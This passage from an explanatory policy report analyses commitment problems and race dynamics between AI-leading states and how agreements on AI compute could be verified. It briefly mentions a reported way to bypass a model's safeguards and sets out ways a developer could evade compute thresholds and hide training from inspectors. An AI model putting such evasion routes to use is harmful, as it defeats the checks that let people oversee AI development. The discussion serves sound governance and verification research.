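Fearon traces the problem to the absence of a third party that could guarantee agreements. In the worked example, a guarantor could save the bargain by threatening the rising state with a penalty greater than 2.33, the value of breaking its promise. This value is more than twice the total benefit that the states divide each period.

The guarantor must also be able to carry out the threat after the shift. An alliance or court that can restrain a state today may be unable to once that state has a large enough lead. Guarantors are most likely to last if they control something the leader will still need, such as chips, energy or large markets.

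Domestic institutions might restrain a government that foreign powers cannot restrain. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more control over the use of force, but they find gaps in both current law and past reform bills. A 2014 bill that never became law defined a significant armed conflict partly as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a week. Under current law, the president can limit notice of covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. Rivals would also have to trust that a later Congress would keep the restrictions.

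A deposit could replace some of the guarantor's power. The leading state would place something valuable with a neutral party and lose it if it broke its word. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with such an escrow arrangement:

- **Return date:** if the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack the next day.
- **Size:** a deposit that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. If AI multiplied the benefit in the worked example by ten, the gain from breaking the promise would rise from 2.33 to about 23, while the deposit stayed the same.
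- **Theft:** a state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also seize the deposit.

Patell and Guest suggest that the leader deposit AI chips in another country, where they could stay indefinitely while the leader used them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the leader broke its promise, so the leader would have to overpower its rival and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they say it is far from obvious that it should.

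### Transfers that the leader cannot take back

If no promise about the future is believable, the leading state could hand something over now. Many plans for sharing the benefits of AI, including the Collaborative and the bargain that Stafford and Trager propose, depend on what the state hands over and whether it can later take that back or make it worthless.

A state that leads in AI can stop future payments to other states whenever it likes, though money it has already paid is hard to recover. It can also cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. Chips in the recipient's country are harder to take back, unless the supplier can disable them remotely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes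 remote off-switches as a possible penalty for countries or companies that violate safety standards. The supplier could use the same switches to withdraw benefits it had promised to share.

Model weights are the hardest thing to take back after a transfer, because the recipient can copy them. This makes the transfer believable, but it also means nobody can undo it if the model turns out to be dangerous or a third party steals the weights. The weights may also lose much of their value when the leader builds a better model, so a single transfer does not settle what the recipient will get later.

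The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can withdraw access to AI models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

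According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique it had reviewed exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said it was working to restore access. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in taking this view. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

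The episode bears on whether foreign users can rely on access to a leading state's AI. It is not an example of a state exploiting its lead, since nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Washington was trying to extract concessions from other countries. But a country that had given up its own AI program in exchange for these models would have lost them that day, through an order that neither it nor Anthropic had agreed to. A company's contract with a foreign government cannot prevent this, because the company has to obey the law at home. The only deterrent visible in this case is that cutting off foreigners also cut off Americans, which made the order more harmful to the country that issued it. A company that could reliably check its users' nationality would remove that deterrent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's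 guide for clients, says that companies now need to consider such checks.

Sharing benefits can still be worthwhile for development, and it may reduce fear if a rival already thinks a decisive lead is unlikely. But access is a weak incentive to give up an AI program. Hardware or capabilities that the recipient controls would be a stronger incentive, but the leading state has more reason to refuse to provide them.

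### How quickly could AI shift power?

The argument depends on speed, and experts disagree about it. Brundage says that decisions by private AI companies already change the competitive balance within weeks and months, and he expects the pace to increase as AI contributes more to innovation. Patell and Guest describe how a country with better AI could use it to build the next generation sooner, so that a small lead would grow with each round. They present this as a possibility, and their case for restraint does not depend on it.

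The number of months by which one country trails another is, by itself, a poor measure of the balance of power. Suppose that capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A country six months behind then has about 70% of the leader's capability. If AI-led research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same delay would leave it with 12.5%. These figures are also invented, but they show that if progress accelerates, the gap in capability can widen even when the delay stays constant. If progress does not accelerate and rivals keep catching up, power may shift in steps small enough for bargaining.

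Better AI also has to give a state more military or economic power before it can break a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon is much more skeptical. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let even a weak state destroy some of an attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

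To escape this vulnerability, an AI-enabled state would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defender could also add decoys or hide more weapons. A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle a bomb into the country. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design takes time to deploy, since people have to build factories and reorganize armies around it.

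If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state's *p*₂ cannot fall far where its survival is at stake. His argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. His earlier work also suggests that a declining state may fight over the terms of peace even if it does not expect an invasion. A nuclear arsenal protects a country from conquest but does not guarantee its share of trade, technology or influence. But few governments would risk nuclear war over such losses.

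Governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that the fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike is possible. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. To reassure China, a promise by the US government might therefore have to cover private companies too.

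In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's main study of the subject, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios for how such fears could lead to an attack. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Their conclusions rest on political analysis of hypothetical cases, as those of any study of AGI and war must for now.

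The worked example illustrates one reason a leader might be the more dangerous party. Suppose a state could secure 0.8 of the benefit today but only 0.5 next period, when it expects its rival to have caught up. Acting now is worth 7.0 to the state, while waiting is worth at most 4.6, or 6.4 on Powell's more generous assumption. The leader is now the declining state, and its rival cannot credibly promise restraint after catching up. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect to catch up need to trust the leader's promise of restraint only until they have done so. But the leader is most tempted to break that promise shortly before they catch up.

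## When does competition between AI states become a race that none of them wants?

A state that fears a rival will take the lead in AI may try to take it first. If the rival reasons the same way, both speed up, and each may take risks that it would not take without a rival. Neither wants this race if both would have preferred to go slowly together.

Competing states do not always prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government confident of winning may prefer to race. The two sides then have no shared interest for an agreement to protect, though a disaster could still harm everyone else. Where both sides do prefer mutual restraint, the outcome depends largely on how much a state gains by racing while its rival holds back.

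### One word for two games

The table scores each outcome for one of two states. Only the payoff for racing alone differs between the columns.

| What happens | A lead is tempting | A lead is unattractive |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

If taking the lead is tempting, the states face the same enforcement problem as with the fishing quotas. Racing is worth one point more whatever the rival does, so two rational states both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. They face an assurance problem instead if the lead is unattractive. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds one half. A state might have these second payoffs if it thinks hurried development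 could cause an accident at home even when it has no close rival.

These games need different institutions. If racing alone is worth 4 points, inspections are not enough, because a state that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make restraint the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If racing alone is worth 2 points, no penalty is necessary. A state that puts *p* at 0.4 will race, but it will hold back if reliable evidence raises its estimate to 0.6.

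The two states may also have different payoffs. Suppose one is tempted by a lead and the other is not. The tempted state races whatever its rival does. The other would have kept an agreement, but it races too, because against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Better information doesn't prevent this, because once the second state knows its rival will race, it has no reason to wait.

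### Why retaliation has to remain possible

AI development continues for years, so a state can respond to cheating later. The earlier threshold for the discount factor in the enforcement problem, *d* ≥ 1/3, assumes that the victim can always retaliate by ending cooperation for good.

Let *q* be the probability that the victim can still retaliate. If it can, both states race from then on and the cheater gets 1 per round; otherwise the cheater keeps getting 4. With *d* = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating is worth 4 now, plus 9 in later rounds if the victim can retaliate or 36 if it can't. Its expected value is therefore 4 + 9*q* + 36(1 − *q*) = 40 − 27*q*, so restraint lasts only if *q* is at least 10/27, or about 0.37.

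For any discount factor *d*, the condition is *q* × *d* ≥ 1/3, so even a state that values the future as much as the present will cheat if *q* is below 1/3. In trade or fishing, *q* is close to 1 because a country that loses one season can still close its market or send out its boats in the next. A large enough lead in AI could bring *q* close to zero, for example if the leader could disable its rival's data centers or do research so fast that the rival never caught up.

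A decisive lead would probably also be worth more than 4 per round. If it were worth 10 whenever the victim could not respond, *q* would have to be at least 64/81, or about 0.79. As a lead becomes decisive, the prize grows and punishment becomes less likely, and reciprocity fails for both reasons. The weaker state can then rely only on the leader's promise, which the leader has little reason to keep.

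### When speed costs safety

The payoffs so far are invented. Formal models of AI races derive them from a choice that each competitor makes between speed and safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

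Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. It also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill counts for more than risk-taking (a high *μ*), when they dislike each other less (a low *e*), and when there are fewer of them (a low *n*).

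Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. If capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so at maximum enmity a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only in the rows where both enmity and the importance of skill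 are low.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With *e* and *μ* both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. But a project counts as a competitor in the model only if it could plausibly finish first, and probably few of the 72 could.

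The model is a worst case in some respects. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others, and the team with the highest score always wins.

### Does it help to know how far a rival has come?

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep the trade-off between safety and speed but allow for luck. Two states compete, with performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, and the first wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)). Here *m*, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and over 99% if *m* is 50.

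Races generally become more dangerous as decisiveness (*m*) rises, because cutting corners gains a state little when *m* is low and the result is mostly luck. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race and develop the technology safely, while two states that learn they are close may both abandon caution. The calming effect of learning that one is far behind is stronger when decisiveness is low. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

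Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high near the end of a well-understood project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then greatly increased its spending. It tested the weapon while some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

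Four other cases illustrate the effects of information:

- **Missiles, 1950s:** Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Satellites, 1957:** Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, accelerated the American program and launched a satellite four months later.
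- **Non-Proliferation Treaty:** Most states know that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept peaceful technology instead of racing.
- **South Africa, 1970s and 1980s:** The government built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start programs in response.

The missile case is the most persuasive of the four, because a false belief led to a buildup that accurate information might have prevented. The South African case fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues class it as a small gap with a capable leader, but six weapons did not put South Africa close to either superpower. Secrecy may have prevented a regional race, but that is a different claim. The researchers chose all four cases as illustrations that fit the model, so the cases do not test it.

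In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but trailing AI developers also train and release powerful systems. When the model is extended to include danger from the loser's tests, both states spend less on safety because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution.

These findings are compatible with the assurance problem, where information can stop a race, because the states learn different things in each case. In the race models they learn how capable a rival is and have no agreement to keep, whereas in the assurance problem they learn whether the rival is holding back. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information plays a different role once agreements are possible, because states can then make their conduct depend on what others do. A Commission on Frontier AI that published a ranking that showed the two leading countries close together might encourage both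 to cut corners. An inspector who confirmed only that each country was within an agreed limit would not create that danger.

### When shared danger leads to restraint

Neither model lets a competitor slow down and see how the other responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time. The maximum speed is 1, and safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

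Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the results depend on the disaster rate as follows:

| Effective disaster rate from racing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 | The firms race, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium |
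| From 0.5 to (1 − *g*)*α* = 1 | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above 1 | Pacing is stable and racing at all times is not |

Below the lower limit, both firms earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, so both prefer to race, although the public might object to the risk. Between the limits, both would prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This resembles the assurance problem.

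Secrecy can turn this competition into an enforcement problem. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can cheat and build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before the rival responds is below some maximum. When the danger is above that range, they can sustain pacing however long the delay, because the danger alone deters cheating.

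The model also offers some support for the AI Safety Project as a way to reduce racing between states, because faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by pacing. With a constant disaster rate of 0.3 and the same *α* and *β*, the firms race if *g* is 0.5, but only pacing is stable if *g* is 0.9. This result depends on the firms limiting themselves to what safety knowledge allows. If competitors instead responded to better safety methods by releasing riskier systems sooner, the benefit could disappear.

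*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes. A firm that thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops has less reason to stop first, and when trust between the firms falls below a certain level, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

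Neither paper models a decisive lead, in which one firm could disable the other. In the pacing model, a firm that falls behind can always speed up again, so its threat to resume racing remains credible (in the terms used earlier, *q* stays at 1). If one state could permanently disable another's AI program, the threat of future retaliation would no longer support pacing. The models also assume that competitors know how likely a disaster is, whereas governments disagree about this, as do advisers within the same government.

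People may also race for reasons that these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards but added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe development, which willingness to take risks did not explain on its own. The participants were not governments, and an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment shows little about how states would treat a shared danger.

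### Are the United States and China in a race?

Some commentators doubt that the United States and China want the same thing from AI. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) argues that American companies are pursuing ever more capable systems while China concentrates on putting AI to use. Rapley imagines Xi Jinping responding to an American request to slow down by telling the United States to bring its own AI under control.

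Chinese policy partly supports this. In August 2025 China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry and public services. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. But sharing models is also a way to compete, since it gives other countries an alternative to American systems. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

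The American position is clearer. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At a summit in Shenzhen two months later, he called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence" and rejected "globalist regulation". His government restricts China's access to advanced chips but has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors, which suggests that keeping China behind is not its only aim.

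A government determined to lead in AI can draw a government with different goals into a race. Even if China cared mostly about using AI, it would have reason to speed up if it expected the United States to turn a lead in capability into military or economic pressure.

A second objection is that talk of a race helps cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They argue that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side considers a reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other. Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, asks whether the leading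 powers can compete without their rivalry becoming a permanent confrontation.

This objection is strongest in the assurance problem. If talk of a race lowers each state's estimate of *p* from 0.6 to 0.4, both start racing and the prediction comes true. If a lead is tempting enough, they would race anyway, and changing the language would achieve little unless it also changed how much they valued a lead. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports the objection. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the United States continued the project after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so fear of a rival was not its only motive.

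The United States and China have agreed to some cooperation on AI despite their competition. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. He also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI.

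Public statements are imperfect evidence, because Trump has domestic reasons to boast of a lead and Xi has diplomatic reasons to present China as generous. Trump has cited staying ahead as a reason to avoid new safeguards, but his statements don't show whether he would accept limits if he could be sure that China was keeping the same ones. A government that would accept limits on that condition mainly needs reliable information about its rival. A government that would still refuse would also have to face a penalty for racing.

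## What would an institution for mutual restraint have to do?

Mutual restraint means that the leading AI states accept reciprocal limits on their own development or use of AI. An institution that helped them keep such limits would have to define the restricted activity, record what each state has at the start, check compliance without exposing secrets, divide the limits into reciprocal steps, respond to breaches, and settle how the agreement changes or ends. Ho and colleagues designed none of their four institutions for this work, though the Governance Organization could do part of it.

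### Two earlier agreements between rivals

Rival powers have limited their most important weapons before. Five naval powers did so in Washington in 1922, as did the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, through the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and a treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defenses.

| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
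| Members | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | United States, Soviet Union |
| Notable outsiders | Germany, Soviet Russia | Britain, France, China |
| What they counted | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Launchers for long-range missiles; missile-defense sites and interceptors |
| How they checked | Each navy's own declarations, plus ordinary intelligence | Satellites and other remote sensing |
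| What escaped the limits | The number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Warheads per missile; bombers |
| How it ended | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 | The launcher freeze had a five-year term; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |

The Washington treaty stopped a race in battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. But the treaty limited cruisers only in size, to 10,000 tons each, and not in number. Several navies then competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size, until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on totals in 1930. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons, and no inspector had the right to measure them.

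SALT I froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside. The United States was already fitting some missiles with three warheads each, and the Soviet Union soon did the same, so both arsenals grew during the freeze.

The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses because a state with strong defenses might no longer fear retaliation. In the race model, the treaty kept *q*, the chance that a victim can still respond, close to 1. An AI agreement might need a similar rule, such as a ban on preparing attacks on the other side's data centers.

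Both agreements included few states beyond those that led in the weapon concerned. An AI agreement on that model would include the United States and China. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, suggests that a broader treaty could still represent the whole world if the nations with the most AI expertise had permanent seats or extra votes.

### Choosing what to limit

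A useful limit covers something that is dangerous and that other states can observe. Negotiators sometimes have to limit only what they can observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but did not ban underground tests.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this example against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He is especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. According to the newspaper, he offers SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on this process. It objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI system is training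 its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

The objection is right about satellites but weaker for inspectors who can measure activity inside the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical controls on AI chips and data centers. In tests where nobody was trying to hide anything, software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Recursive self-improvement also includes finished models writing code and planning experiments, and the chip activity from that work may look much like ordinary customer use.

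Computing power is easier to count than self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But Ansari lists several ways around such a threshold. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit. It could also let a finished model use more computation each time it answers. Algorithms also improve, so developers need less computation each year for the same result. A cap on training compute could therefore fail as the cap on launchers did, because the danger could grow while the count stayed the same.

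Governments could limit certain uses instead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives as examples the use of AI in nuclear systems, in military research, and in AI research that could set off uncontrolled development. It largely leaves how to detect these uses to future work. A limit on overall capability would most directly address what governments fear, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

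The Commission could advise on which activities are dangerous, and the Governance Organization could turn that advice into technical definitions, but neither would settle whether the definitions serve their purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors may prove that a model used fewer than X operations or scored below Y on a test without showing that it is safe.

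### Declaring a starting point

Before states can check compliance with a limit, each has to declare its AI chips, large data centers and the major models it is training. The Governance Organization could collect these declarations, since its mildest form of monitoring is self-reporting by states.

Agreeing on a fair starting point would be harder. A freeze at current levels would preserve the leader's technological advantage, and Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see such a proposal as fair. The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, and resentment of that ratio contributed to Japan's withdrawal. The United States accepted the Soviet lead in launchers partly because it was ahead in bombers and multiple warheads. The United States and China might look for a similar trade between chips, electricity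 supply and models, but these are hard to measure in a common unit.

A truthful declaration could also be embarrassing. China would have to list chips that reached it despite American export controls, and might do so only if Washington promised not to pursue the suppliers. None of the four institutions has the task of negotiating such a bargain.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Verification is especially difficult in AI because the evidence is itself valuable. An inspector who can see everything could steal the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show state A that state B is following the rules while keeping both states' most important secrets secure. The main report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), covers five families of possible agreements. The Initiative's researchers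 wrote it with outside contributors, including staff from the think tank IAPS. According to IAPS, the report is based on pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, to make its conclusions more robust.

Baker and colleagues divide the work into four questions:

- Did the declared computation produce the declared models and outputs?
- Do those models, their data and their code have the properties that the rules require?
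- Does the declared work account for all the computing done in known data centers?
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Their answers apply to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They deliberately leave out smaller projects so that verification doesn't intrude on ordinary users.

To find hidden facilities, inspectors would start by tracking advanced chips from the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants made these chips in 2023, so a registry could give each chip an identity when it was made and follow it until it was destroyed. To check a chip's location, trusted servers would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run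 for several years. Inspectors would need other evidence to find chips that left the factory before the registry existed. They could look for large data centers, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect.

At a declared data center, inspectors can count the machines and compare them with the registry. This requires no new technology, but it takes many people and reveals little about what the chips do between visits.

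Inspectors could check what the chips have done by comparing the computation a site has performed with what its owner declares. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they average 40% of that speed for 90 days. The site has performed about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If its owner declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵, the remaining 1.1 × 10²⁵ are unexplained, which is more than the European threshold. But if inspectors know only that the chips ran at between 35% and 45% of full speed, their estimate of the total has a range of 0.8 × 10²⁵, nearly enough to hide a run at the threshold. Baker and colleagues list improving estimates of chip utilization among the problems researchers still have to solve.

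Inspectors also need to know that the declared run took place. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals, and compare the results. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95% of the time. Inspectors could do this on a small cluster of computers that both sides have examined and guard together, so that the model never leaves their joint control. Researchers have yet to develop versions of this method that are both efficient and provably secure.

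Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. Three depend on hardware and three on people. The readiness ratings below combine their findings with Ansari's.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that have gone missing | Near-term; analysis of trade data works now |
| Inspection of data centers | Undeclared machines at known sites | Works now |
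| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of what each chip did | Needs research; some basic features are in use |
| Devices that tap data between chips | Differences between declared and actual work | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated training | Computation missing from the declaration | Simple metering works now; the analysis needs research |
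| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that staff know about | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | In use now, with uncertain effectiveness |

Physical inspection is the only one of the six mechanisms Ansari classes as verification that is ready for use. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The opportunity to require them may not last that long, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips.

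Some doubts about hardware apply less to governments than to individual cheats. A state with specialized laboratories can open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands would be impractical. Ansari is more worried that a government could plant a flaw during design or manufacturing and compromise an entire production run. He argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can find evidence of tampering.

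A developer might also spread its training over many sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

Whistleblowers and interviews are the least technical methods. Their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. A project with thousands of staff is harder to keep secret than one with 50. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which would be particularly hard in a state that controls its press and courts.

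Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If six layers each had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 88% of violations. In the race example, where racing alone gains a state one extra point, the penalty needed to deter cheating would fall from more than 3.3 points with one layer to just over 1.1 with all six. These numbers are invented, and the layers would not be fully independent, because a well-hidden data center would escape the inspectors, the network taps and the power meters all at once.

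False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. Suppose software checks 1,000 computer clusters, 10 of which are secretly training AI, and classifies both kinds of cluster correctly 95% of the time. It will probably flag nine or ten of the clusters that are secretly training AI and about 50 of the others. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring based on power use raises false alarms. Inspectors would therefore need a second method to confirm a suspicion before governments acted on it.

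The Governance Organization seems best suited to run inspections and the registry. The Safety Project could develop and test the missing technology, although Ho and colleagues didn't give it that task. National governments would continue to gather intelligence. Cooperating on the technology may require some trust. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex security technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

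### Moving in steps

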